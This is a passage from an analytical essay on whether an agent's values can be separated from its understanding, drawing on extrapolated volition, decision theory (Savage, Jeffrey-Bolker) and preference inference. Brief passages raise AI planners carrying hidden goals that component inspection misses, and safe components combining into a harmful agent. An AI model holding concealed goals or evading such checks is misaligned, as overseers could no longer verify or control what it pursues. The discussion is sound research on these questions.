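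This objection goes too far if it assumes that correcting a person's beliefs means removing all of them, since true memories would not need correcting. It is much stronger for people whose goals depend on false beliefs. One commenter cited the man behind Time Cube, a website which claimed that every day is really four days happening at once. His identity and values may depend so much on his delusions that there is no principled way to say what he would want without them. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky's proposal works for a person only to the extent that their beliefs and desires are separate. Another commenter warned against using common sense to predict the output of a process that nobody yet knows how to specify, and the first agreed that his prediction was very uncertain.

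Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do less as a person's wishes became more contradictory, which he called *muddle*, or as the extrapolation became less predictable, which he called *spread*. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to promote it. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the machine should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them.

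These precautions protect people from doubtful extrapolations, but they might not reveal that someone had drawn the line in the wrong place. The woman's two helpers each reach a clear answer, with no muddle or spread. Yudkowsky recognised the related problem that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different final ones. He suggested that the machine could survey the possibilities to see whether one was obviously best, but he didn't claim to know that one would be.

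A helper could avoid having to separate Fred's values from his understanding by telling him where the diamond is, or by predicting what he would say if told. This works well for a simple fact. But Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to program a superintelligent machine. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, which might change his values. Yudkowsky accepts this because he wants to include moral growth, but it means the procedure doesn't hold Fred's values fixed.

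Replacing a person's beliefs while keeping her values requires separability in mechanism. For someone working only with a model of her, separability in description might be enough, but only if exactly one description is correct. If the correction involves a lot of learning, it also requires separability over time.

### Building an agent from parts

A designer can build the division into a new mind without first finding it in an existing one. *Decomposing Agency* (2024) divides agency into four components. For example, someone making a cup of tea wants the tea (a goal), has hands and legs (implementation capacity), knows where the kettle is (situational awareness), and decides to go downstairs and switch it on (planning capacity). Situational awareness and planning both belong to understanding, while implementation capacity is the ability to act. The paper calls its division rough and probably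 not quite right. It says the components may be thoroughly intertwined in some agents, and claims only that they are separate in some possible agents.

People already split these components between them in various ways.

| Example | One party supplies | The other supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A client and a coach | Goals, knowledge of the situation and action | Plans |
| A patient and a doctor who prescribes treatment at home | Goals and action | Knowledge of the situation and plans |
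| An employer and someone hired to build a website | Goals, the overall plan and the wider knowledge behind it | Action, with the local knowledge and planning it requires |
| A patient in a coma and the treating doctor | Goals | Everything else |

AI might allow designers to separate the components more fully, since they could build a system that made useful plans for its users without having goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but not pursue goals, is a similar idea. *Decomposing Agency* points out that people can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to break in, so planning for a goal doesn't require having it. But in practice it may be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals, and users might worry that its developers had deliberately hidden some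 in it.

The authors ask whether separate components would be easier to inspect, verify and upgrade, but don't claim to know. One of them wrote in a later review that the essay raises many more questions than it answers.

The split also has drawbacks. A designer has to pass goals and facts from one component to another. One reader of *Decomposing Agency* added that some knowledge of a situation is more useful for some goals than for others, and that capable agents plan how to find out what they don't know. The reader therefore expected components that had developed together to work better than components that a designer mixed freely, though it was hard to say how much better. One author replied that human perception seems to have the same feature. By the time we are aware of looking at something, our brains have already partly interpreted it, presumably because this is faster than keeping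 observation and understanding apart.

This approach relies on separability in mechanism, and a rough separation may not be enough for a designer who wants to check each component on its own. If a planner contains a hidden goal, inspecting the component labelled "goals" won't reveal it. Components that pass every individual check can also do harm together. In the discussion of *Decomposing Agency*, one commenter warned that someone who connected a system that only answers questions to one that acts on the answers could accidentally create a harmful agent, such as a content recommender. Letting the components keep learning together might improve the whole system, but the designer would then have to check them again.

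## The view that the division is only one way of describing an agent

Some writers think that to say a woman expects rain and wants to stay dry is to summarise what she does, and that a different summary might work just as well. Someone who builds an agent from components can point to the one that holds its goals, but nobody can do this with a person or an animal, and these writers think there is no such component to find. One of Wei Dai's readers took this view in the discussion of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. The reader wrote that nobody expects to find a utility function by cutting an animal open, but that one can build a model that behaves as the animal does and learn from the model's utility function.

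The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as crediting a system with beliefs and goals when the system is too complex for us to explain by its physics or its design. Several accounts of its beliefs and goals can then be equally valid, as long as each successfully predicts its behaviour.

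The main argument for the view is that many pairs of beliefs and values fit the same choices. The results below suggest that a neighbour who sees a woman leave her umbrella at home might not find the right pair even if he knew every choice she would ever make.

### A pound on a wet day

Savage proved that only one pair of probabilities and a utility function fits an agent's preferences, provided the utility function gives an outcome the same number in every state. Without that restriction, many other pairs fit the same preferences.

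Suppose the woman puts the chance of rain at 0.3, so her odds are 3:7. We can multiply the odds by 3, which makes them 9:7 and raises the chance of rain to 0.5625, and then divide every utility in the rain column by 3.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| New probabilities | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | |
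| Take the umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.625 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4.375 |

Both expected utilities have shrunk by the same factor, so she still takes the umbrella. The same would happen with any other act, because the higher odds of rain exactly make up for the lower utilities.

The most she will pay for the rain ticket doesn't show how likely she thinks rain is. If she will pay at most 30 pence, she may think the chance of rain is 0.3, or she may think it is 0.5625 but value a pound only a third as much on a wet day, perhaps because she spends her money at an open-air market. On either reading, her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, including the requirement that she prefer more money to less whatever the weather.

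Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how general the difficulty is. Any probabilities can be made to fit an agent's choices with some set of utilities, as long as no state gets probability zero. He illustrates this with an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane about two currencies. In a version of it, a pound will be worth one euro if the Reds win an election and half a euro if the Blues win. A voter is equally willing to bet pounds on either party. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to her whoever wins will conclude that she gives each party a chance of 1/2.

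A second observer offers her bets in euros. A euro will buy two pounds if the Blues win but only one if the Reds do, so she will pay twice as much for a ticket that pays a euro if the Blues win as for one that pays a euro if the Reds win. If this observer assumes that a euro is worth the same to her whoever wins, he will conclude that she gives the Reds a 1/3 chance. Both observers have read her choices correctly, and they disagree only because they used different currencies.

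Many decision theorists have concluded that choices reveal a person's beliefs only about events she can influence. If she would pay to make rain more likely, she must expect to be better off if it rains, but a bet on weather she can't change doesn't show this. Baccelli argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because some alternatives to expected utility theory leave less room for redescription, so choices can sometimes reveal beliefs even about events outside a person's control. But he doesn't think this makes the problem any less embarrassing for people who want to infer beliefs from choices.

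An observer could also ask her what she would do if her beliefs were different. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker 1987) extends a method of this kind that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind devised. Suppose we ask her what she would pay for the rain ticket if the chance of rain were 1/2. She should say 50 pence if a pound is worth the same to her in any weather, but only 25 if a pound is worth a third as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Once we know which is true, we can work out what she really thinks the chance of rain is.

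An economist who accepts only actual choices as evidence can't use her answer. That restriction may be sensible in economics, since people often misjudge what they would do. But it is a poor reason to think there is no definite division between her beliefs and her values, because she might know that she has less use for money when rain cancels the market.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker framework

In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey brought probability and value closer together by assigning both to propositions. Savage's agent ranks acts, whereas Jeffrey's ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that each is true. A proposition can be about the weather, her own actions or anything else. Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a desirability V(X). Schwarz sets out Jeffrey's rule connecting the two in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. If A and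 B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a friend will visit on only one day of the weekend, and the agent would prefer Saturday. The news that the friend will visit on Saturday or Sunday is then better than the news that the visit will be on Sunday, but worse than the news that it will be on Saturday.

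The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences can be represented in this way. The central condition, which Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, restates, is that "A or B" must always rank between A and B when the two are incompatible and she prefers one to the other. But the resulting probabilities and desirabilities are not unique. Given one pair that fits, we can make others with the formulas

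P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

where a, b, c and d are numbers that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the ranking in the same order. Second, cV(X) + d must be positive for every possible X, so that no probability is negative. Third, cV(X) + d must equal 1 when X is a proposition certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

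Suppose a woman is waiting to hear whether she got a job. She thinks her chance is 0.5. News that she got the job would be worth 1 to her, and news that she didn't would be worth −1. Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She got the job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| She didn't get it | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| She either did or didn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

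On the first description, she thinks success and failure equally likely and cares equally about each. On the second, she is fairly confident but dreads failure. On both, she ranks good news above no news and no news above bad news. The two rankings would still agree with more propositions, because V′ always rises when V does.

The programmer Vladimir Nesov found a similar result by a different route. Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian utility*, starts by adjusting the utilities so that they are all positive and average 1. This is harmless, since a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary. In the job example, the utilities become 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each by its probability gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1 just as probabilities do. Nesov called this second set of numbers "shouldness", or Q. The expected utility of any event A is then

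EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

So two probability measures can represent her preferences without a utility function. In the job example, Q equals P′ in the table, so what Nesov calls shouldness counts as her beliefs in the second description.

Nesov also mixes the two measures, taking P′ = αP + (1 − β)Q and Q′ = βQ + (1 − α)P, and notes that the new pair gives the same ranking as the old one. (The algebra requires α + β > 1, with both new measures positive, rather than α > β as in his post.) He concludes that P is no more a record of knowledge than Q is, since both are just devices for representing preferences.

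In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski draws this as a picture, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event X is an arrow that goes P(X) to the right and P(X) × V(X) up, so its slope is the event's value. To combine two events that can't both happen, he joins their arrows end to end. Rotating the whole picture changes every event's probability and value but keeps the arrows in the same order, unless the rotation makes some probabilities negative.

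In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right. Either a golden city (worth 1) is on the left and bandits (worth −1) are on the right, or a swamp (worth −0.5) is on the left and a pleasant village (worth 0.5) is on the right. She thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and doesn't yet know which way she will go. The table applies the formulas from the job example instead of Demski's rotation.

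| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left, finds the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Goes left, finds the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Goes right, finds the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Goes right, finds bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

On the first description, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. On the second, the values are 0.22 and −0.29, so she goes left either way. But on the second description, her choice becomes evidence about the city. The probability that the city exists is 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right.

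One reader asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact in this way. Demski agreed that it was weird, but replied that it follows from the framework's axioms, and that axioms like Savage's, which rule it out, are cheating. The correlation still gives us a reason to prefer the first description. The traveller presumably knows that walking left won't put a city there, and that the city's location hasn't influenced her choice. If so, the second description is wrong about her beliefs, even though it fits her ranking perfectly.

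Some people use such redescriptions in practice. Another reader compared Demski's rotation to the "risk-neutral" probabilities that traders use to price financial contracts. Suppose investors think the chance of a slump is 0.25, and a pound is worth twice as much to them in a slump as otherwise. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays one pound in a slump will cost 40 pence. A trader can set prices as if the chance were 0.4 and a pound were always worth the same, without believing that a slump is that likely.

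Preferences settle some facts about beliefs, so Demski goes too far in suggesting that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". The formulas don't change the probability of any proposition that is neither good nor bad news. If the job applicant has no stake in a coin toss, the probability of heads is 1/2 under every description.

An agent's preferences can also determine which of two outcomes it thinks more likely. Nesov points out that someone who thinks outcomes a, b and c equally likely, and prefers a to b and b to c, must prefer "a or c" to "b or c". Suppose a woman likes apples best, pears second and lemons least, but would rather hear that a box contains a pear or a lemon than that it contains an apple or a lemon. She must think a pear more likely than an apple. If she thought an apple at least as likely, she would rather hear "an apple or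 a lemon", because she likes apples more. Every description that fits her preferences must therefore treat the pear as more likely.

Dai offered a practical reason for preferring a probability and a utility to two probability measures. An agent with two measures would have to update both whenever it learned something, whereas an agent with a utility function only has to update its probabilities. But this doesn't help us choose between the two descriptions of the job applicant, since each has a set of probabilities to update and a set of utilities that don't need updating.

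### What would make the pair unique

Jeffrey's framework gives unique probabilities if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If c in the formulas were positive, some proposition would be bad enough to make cV(X) + d negative, which would violate the second condition. If c were negative, some proposition would be good enough to do the same. So c must be 0. The third condition then makes d equal to 1, so P′ is the same as P.

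This requires a lot of the agent. Someone whose values have no upper limit would give up a comfortable life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something sufficiently wonderful. If her values are limited, her preferences may leave her beliefs largely undetermined. For instance, if no news could be better for the job applicant than getting the job, or worse than not getting it, then her preferences can be described using any probability of success between 0 and 1.

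It is less demanding to count her judgements about what is likely as evidence in their own right. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem like Bolker's that starts from both probability and preference, rather than trying to derive probability from preference. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, distinguishes measuring belief by its relation to choice from measuring it by the relations between beliefs, such as being more confident of one thing than another. One such comparison would be enough to settle the job applicant's case. If she thinks she is exactly as likely to get the job as a fair coin is to land heads, then her probability is 0.5, c is 0, and the second description is wrong.

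A defender of the descriptive view can reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since it treats the agent's confidence as a fact beyond her preferences. But the defender must also assume that the agent's preferences are the only facts about her that count. We can usually ask people which of two things they think is more likely, but it is harder to see what could take the place of their answers in an animal or a machine that can't report its confidence.

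### Planners and rewards

Jeffrey, Savage and Nesov consider agents whose preferences are perfectly orderly. People make mistakes, which makes their goals even harder to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function, which scores what the person does in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill and biases.

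Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour. Garry Kasparov's chess moves, for example, are compatible with his wanting to win and choosing moves well, and also with his wanting to lose and choosing moves badly.

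| His planner | His goal |
|---|---|
| Is very good at getting what he wants | To win |
| Is very bad at getting what he wants | To lose |
| Takes whichever move is most rewarding now | To play exactly the moves he plays |
| Plays the same moves whatever the goal | Nothing |

A helper who guesses wrongly could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, the outcome falls far short of the best available under some possible reward function. The shortfall is at least half the largest that any policy could produce under any reward function.

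The observer might try to choose between such pairs by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Solomonoff did. Any program for a planner and its reward function contains enough information to produce the person's behaviour, and a program that produces the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become the third or fourth pair in the table. These two pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Adding two minus signs turns the first pair into the second, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's goal from its opposite. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

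They also argue, though they don't prove, that the correct pair is more complicated than these because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such details. It would also have to take a side on what is rational, though people disagree about this and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

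As with AIXI, the result depends on the choice of language, and someone could design one that gives the correct pair the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would be unreasonable, but they acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. This leaves a gap in the argument, but the gap is of little help in finding the correct pair, because designing such a language would require knowing the pair already.

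People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*, about what others want and how they go wrong. The obvious one is that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out a Kasparov who is trying to lose. But it doesn't rule out a Kasparov whose goal is to play exactly the moves he plays, since he achieves that goal perfectly. To rule him out, we also need to assume that goals are usually about results, such as winning, rather than particular moves.

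Such assumptions can also be too strong. If we assume that people always choose what is best for them, we'll conclude that a man who keeps missing his train wants to miss it. Many researchers assume instead that people make random errors but choose better options more often. This assumption works if he misses a few trains by chance, but not if he always underestimates how long it takes to get to the station.

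Armstrong and Mindermann write throughout of a true reward function and don't say that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. Their complaint is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal this function, and one of their examples suggests where else to look. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Only one possible pair of cards could beat her hand. She calls, which means that they compare hands and the better one wins the money.

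Alice may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he probably will. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, as are her beliefs about who will win, so she calls in both. If we could see how she decides, we could tell the cases apart. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

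This is a strong reply to the view that there can't be a fact about what Alice wants because her call doesn't reveal it. But we also need to know what the parts of her decision process stand for. In a program, a variable labelled "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a brain has no labels. We could show Alice Bob's cards and see whether she still called, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that even this relies on assumptions about how people act on what they know.

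### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither watching a system nor looking inside it can provide an objective measure of how far it is directed at a goal. Among behavioural measures, they mainly criticise one by MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues the goal optimally. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores highly, unlike one that wanders at random.

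If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for it from one that is wandering. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero for any goal that the system can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that it therefore gives zero to every mouse in this maze, whatever the mouse does. This is a limitation of the maze more than of the measure. A score of zero here doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, and an experimenter can test for the goal by adding cheese.

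A stronger objection from those who hold this view is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse heading for the cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want it now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. Experiments can answer many of these questions, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella or feeding the mouse first. An observer still has to decide whether a mouse that eats cheddar but refuses mozzarella "wants cheese", so the phrase is vague. But what the mouse does doesn't depend on the observer, just as a person's height doesn't depend on whom we call tall.

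Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other turn away, she has to work out whether he is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and his choice may depend on what he expects her to think. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent, and suggest only that the models may be inadequate.

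Rajcic and Søgaard use an experiment to argue against looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks to sort points into two groups. Some learned one sorting task and some another. They then trained a classifier to predict which task a network had learned, given its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither a simple classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

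The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A network that sorts points doesn't plan or steer towards anything, so it is doubtful whether it has a goal. The classifiers may also have been the wrong method for finding one, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly allow. A simple check would be to give each network points from both tasks and see which it sorted correctly. If it did well on only one task, its weights must contain information that the classifiers missed. If the networks did equally well on both, they would differ in their training history but might not differ in their "goal". Later experiments on animals and larger networks are a better test of what one can find inside an agent.

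Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is right about the measures they discuss, but it needn't make the measures subjective. Two observers who agree on a model can check how well it predicts the mouse and should get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using these measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and apply the tools in suitable settings.

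They add that what an agent is after may depend partly on its surroundings, a point that also applies to Alice's poker. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, and nothing inside it would then represent cheese as such. In a maze where only cheese is yellow, we could describe its goal as finding cheese or as finding something yellow. But if the maze had a yellow brick at one end and a white cheese at the other, the two descriptions would predict different turns.

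## The view that valuing and understanding work jointly

On the third view of the division, valuing and understanding are different, but neither can function without the other. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow uses what it knows about cheese to pursue its goal, and this knowledge also helps determine what it ends up pursuing. On this view, valuing usually works this way.

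Valuing and understanding could work jointly and still be separate parts of an agent. A violin and a bow make music only together, but a player can replace the bow and keep the violin. To count against separable mechanisms, an argument for the third view must show that nobody could change an agent's values without changing its understanding, or the reverse.

The view's main defender is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt. He asks whether a mind can gain a great deal of understanding and keep its values. He uses "values" loosely, to mean any way that parts of a mind control the mind or the world. A thermostat also exerts control, but he says that calling this "values" stretches the word.

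### Ideas that exert control

One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments is that the parts of an idea constrain one another, which he counts as a kind of control. Sometimes the control is trivial, as when a processor sorts a list. But in a team game, a strategy may exist only in the habits of players who have learned different roles and adapt to each other. Some ideas even involve conflict. In adversarial training, engineers train two programs against each other, such as one that forges pictures and one that tries to detect the forgeries. Putting this idea into practice requires setting up two opposed aims.

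These examples show that some understanding is *about* goals, or requires several agents. But an engineer can understand adversarial training without wanting to forge anything. Benson-Tilsen allows that the control involved in sorting a list may not involve values. His argument therefore applies to values in the ordinary sense only if the control inside an idea helps determine what the whole agent pursues, and it often doesn't.

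He also argues that if one part of a mind understands electricity, the other parts need something from it that they can use, such as a prediction, a plan or a prompt to pay attention. Since they don't understand electricity themselves, they can't verify that what they receive is neutral. It may push the mind towards some outcomes and away from others.

Something similar can happen between people. Suppose a weather office gets more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, so it rounds up the chance of rain in its forecasts. A woman who relies on them will carry her umbrella more often than she would if she knew the true chance. The office's preferences have influenced what she does, and she can't tell this from a single day's forecast.

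She could find out by keeping a record. If it rains on only 60 of the 100 days when the office gives an 80% chance, she can correct for the bias. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a mind can check its own ideas in this way. A mind that doubted its version of Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents and voltages in circuits, could derive them again by observing circuits or by reasoning about electrons. But he replies that checking takes a lot of effort, and that some of the choices made in forming an idea may remain after any spot check. For instance, an office with perfectly accurate forecasts still chooses whether to forecast rain or pollen.

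This argument is better than the one about structure. It shows how values could enter a mind unnoticed, and it applies to any mind whose parts rely on each other's expertise, not only to human minds. But it shows only that understanding *can* carry values. To show that it must, Benson-Tilsen would need to establish that some unchecked choices always remain and always affect what the agent steers towards, and he claims only that they might.

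### Drift or conflict

Benson-Tilsen combines these arguments with two others in a dilemma. Suppose an agent gains a lot of new understanding. If the agent fully absorbs it, he argues, the agent's values will shift, mainly because it states them in concepts that have now changed. If the agent keeps the understanding apart, the understanding must come with another agency that can use and develop it, and the agent will conflict with that agency. A mind that keeps learning is therefore under constant pressure to change its values.

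The villager who wants to please the river spirit may stop believing in it if she studies rivers herself. If she instead hires an engineer to manage the river, she can keep her beliefs, but the engineer has aims of his own, and she can't follow his reasoning well enough to know when he is serving those aims instead of hers.

New understanding can also help agents other than the one who sought it. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of nuclear physics. The scientists who first studied radioactive material were curious about the world and hoped for abundant energy, but their discoveries also made it possible to build weapons that could destroy the world.

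He also applies the dilemma to Solomonoff's method of prediction. The method can discover any regularity that a program can express, and it never changes the language it uses. But a person who runs it doesn't automatically understand what it has found. He argues that unless she does more work to absorb the results, they may amount to an agency in conflict with her. This claim is surprising because the method makes no reference to a goal. Whether the claim is right depends on whether understanding requires agency.

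Both halves of the dilemma are open to doubt. Benson-Tilsen says it isn't clear that absorbed understanding must change an agent's values. He suggests that an agent could avoid such a change by acting on new understanding only when it can describe the consequences unambiguously in its old concepts. The villager might let the engineer build a dam if he can tell her that it won't flood the shrine, but refuse any plan whose effects on the spirit he can't state. She would then get little use out of most of what he knows. Benson-Tilsen also remarks that when a person has an idea and absorbs it, roughly the same agency is at work before and after. If so, ordinary learning need not change anyone's values very much.

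When understanding stays apart, a second agency need not conflict with the first. A patient relies on a doctor whose knowledge she doesn't share, and usually both want her to recover. Conflict requires competing goals, and Benson-Tilsen gives no separate reason to expect them. His best reason for concern is that the agent may be unable to check whether the goals compete.

The dilemma therefore leaves open the possibility that values and understanding can stay separate over time. But it suggests that the disadvantages of keeping them separate grow as the new understanding becomes larger and stranger, because the agent must either forgo it or trust something it can't follow. Benson-Tilsen's tentative answer is that people should want to absorb new understanding, and that their values must somehow be compatible with doing so.

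### Friendship and blueberries

In a later essay, *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen turns from how values change to what they are made of. He proposes that a value consists of aspects of many mental items, such as concepts, memories and skills, organised in a certain way, rather than being a single item alongside them. He calls anything with this structure *diasystemic*, meaning that it runs across the system.

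His first example is friendship. Someone notices a friend in the street more readily than he would notice a slight acquaintance. If they have drifted apart, noticing her may remind him that he cares and so revive the friendship. His skills can have the same effect. If he starts an activity they used to do together, he misses her because he learned to do it with her. Each of these habits supports the others, much as a chef's skill depends on every pan being in its usual place.

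Suppose a man lost everything he knew about his friend and kept only the emotion. On meeting her he would feel a sudden warmth, but he would not know who she was, and they would have no shared habits to draw him back to her. The warmth would probably fade. *Ah Motiva 2* grants that a whole friendship could conceivably regrow from one such moment, but adds that people work like this only when they fall suddenly in love.

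The blueberry example is about a much simpler want. When Benson-Tilsen picks up some blueberries, he is expressing something he values, and he asks where in him that value is. The circuits that control his hands are suited to those hands, and would be different if his hands were very small or had extra fingers. His visual system has learned to pick out blueberries faster than other people's. His spatial memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are.

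*Ah Motiva 2* rejects the objection that these are only tools and that the value lies in some deeper circuit that directs them. It argues that nobody can like blueberries without knowing what they are, and that people learn what things are by handling them. Different hands would have served equally well, but something had to do their job, and whatever does it helps to make the value a value *of blueberries*. People still need these connections after they form more abstract values, because an abstract value has to connect with particular situations. Similarly, Maxwell's equations unified Faraday's experiments on electricity and magnetism, but anyone applying the equations to an experiment must still connect them to its coils and magnets.

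The reply conflates what a person needs in order to acquire a value with what the value consists of once she has it. A woman who loses the use of her hands may want blueberries as much as ever. Her hands once helped her learn what blueberries are, and though her desire no longer depends on her hands, it still depends on her having some idea of blueberries.

The dependence is mainly of valuing on understanding. After a bout of food poisoning, a person may stop liking blueberries while still knowing exactly what they are and where to find them. But she can't forget what blueberries are and go on wanting them as before. So it may be possible to change a value without changing understanding, even where it is impossible to change the understanding and keep the value. Similarly, a GOAL agent can lose the goal of being at home and keep all its beliefs, but the goal is useless to it unless it can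 tell what counts as being at home.

The friendship is harder to divide into valuing and understanding. If the man stopped caring about his friend, he would presumably stop noticing her so quickly in a crowd, so a change in his values would alter his perception. Nothing in the example suggests that the brain stores this quickness separately from his knowledge of her face, though someone could count the quickness as part of valuing and only the knowledge as understanding.

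Benson-Tilsen considers whether this is just a quirk of how humans evolved, so that a more cleanly built mind could keep its values in one place. His answer is "Maybe!" He then makes the weaker claim that human values are *presently* diasystemic, and allows that even this may be partly temporary. For example, a person could write down that someone is a good friend and keep the note safe. If he trusted the note later, it might be enough to express the value, and it would specify the value more precisely than his scattered habits do.

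The two examples therefore support a claim about people, not about agents in general. Even for people, the evidence is plausible but informal, because it relies on the reader's sense of what friendship is like rather than on brain measurements.

### Deciding by parliament

*Ah Motiva 2* also looks for a reason why values might have to depend on understanding in any mind. The essay argues that referring to a real thing means referring to it as it really is, including whatever nobody has yet discovered about it. A value about real things must therefore be ready to take in new understanding. The essay calls such a value *open*, and tests whether open values must also be spread through the mind.

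One example used to support this view is the wish for a parliamentary system of government, which is a value about how to make decisions. People who hold it want members to debate a new question, hear different sides and settle it by agreed rules. They can want this without having a view on what the budget should be. In principle, someone could infer a ranking of outcomes from what the parliament decides, but knowing the ranking in advance might require simulating the whole debate.

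Suppose someone develops a technology that the parliament can't understand and that is powerful enough to shift control elsewhere. The parliament can still deal with anything its members bring before it, so its authority may look complete from the inside. But people with other aims will use the technology and have no reason to hand control back. The essay concludes that a value of this kind won't last in a mind unless it can extend to whatever the mind learns.

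The same would be true if the novelty were a new way of thinking. The parliament might try to ban it, but the officers enforcing the ban, whom the essay calls the "Understanding Police", would have to understand the new thinking well enough to recognise it in disguise.

Benson-Tilsen compares the parliamentary value to a table, which holds up many objects but remains separate from them. He doesn't regard the value as spread through the mind. The example is evidence against the idea that an open value must be entangled with everything else, and it gives some support to separation, because the wording of the instruction "let parliament decide" could stay the same while members' understanding grew without limit.

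The example does show that a value can lose influence if the agent's understanding grows in ways that value can't use. But this requires competing values that can use the new understanding better. An agent like AIXI scores every plan with the same utility function, so it has no such competing values.

Some values also create other values by interpreting what is already in the mind. In the essay's example, someone concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She already used her voice for speaking. Thinking of it as an instrument is a new understanding, and it becomes the core of a new value. But this happens only because she already wanted to live as God intended. Someone without that wish could see that her voice would make a good instrument and still have no interest in singing.

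### Understanding that is never finished

Benson-Tilsen's parliament has to keep up with new ways of thinking indefinitely, and *An Advent of Thought* (Kaarel, 2025) argues that there will always be more of them. The first eight of its 24 planned short notes include the claim that thinking, like mathematics, is an *infinite* endeavour. This means roughly that after any finite amount of progress, more of importance remains to be done than has been done. A mind that kept getting better at mathematics would go on changing how it thinks at nearly every level.

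Kaarel planned to devote notes 9 to 18 to valuing and its relation to understanding, but had not added them to the series by August 2026. The only hint of their argument in the published notes is a footnote in *An Advent of Thought* about whether anyone could write down axioms for ethics, as mathematicians have done for most of mathematics. Kaarel writes that such a system would have to contain our understanding as well as our values, and that it would soon be out of date because we should always remain open to thinking in new ways. Fixing the values and letting only the understanding change would require a "principled cleavage" between the two, which Kaarel doubts anyone can make. Kaarel leaves the reasons for the later notes.

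One commenter objected that a short, fixed learning algorithm can learn everything there is to learn, however much that is. Human genes seem to build such an algorithm into the brain. If that is right, a designer might hope to attach a goal to the fixed algorithm, even though what it learns is endless. Kaarel replied that adults do mathematics with far more than evolution gives a fetus, and that if people can remake their thinking to be much better, the algorithm they were born with matters less.

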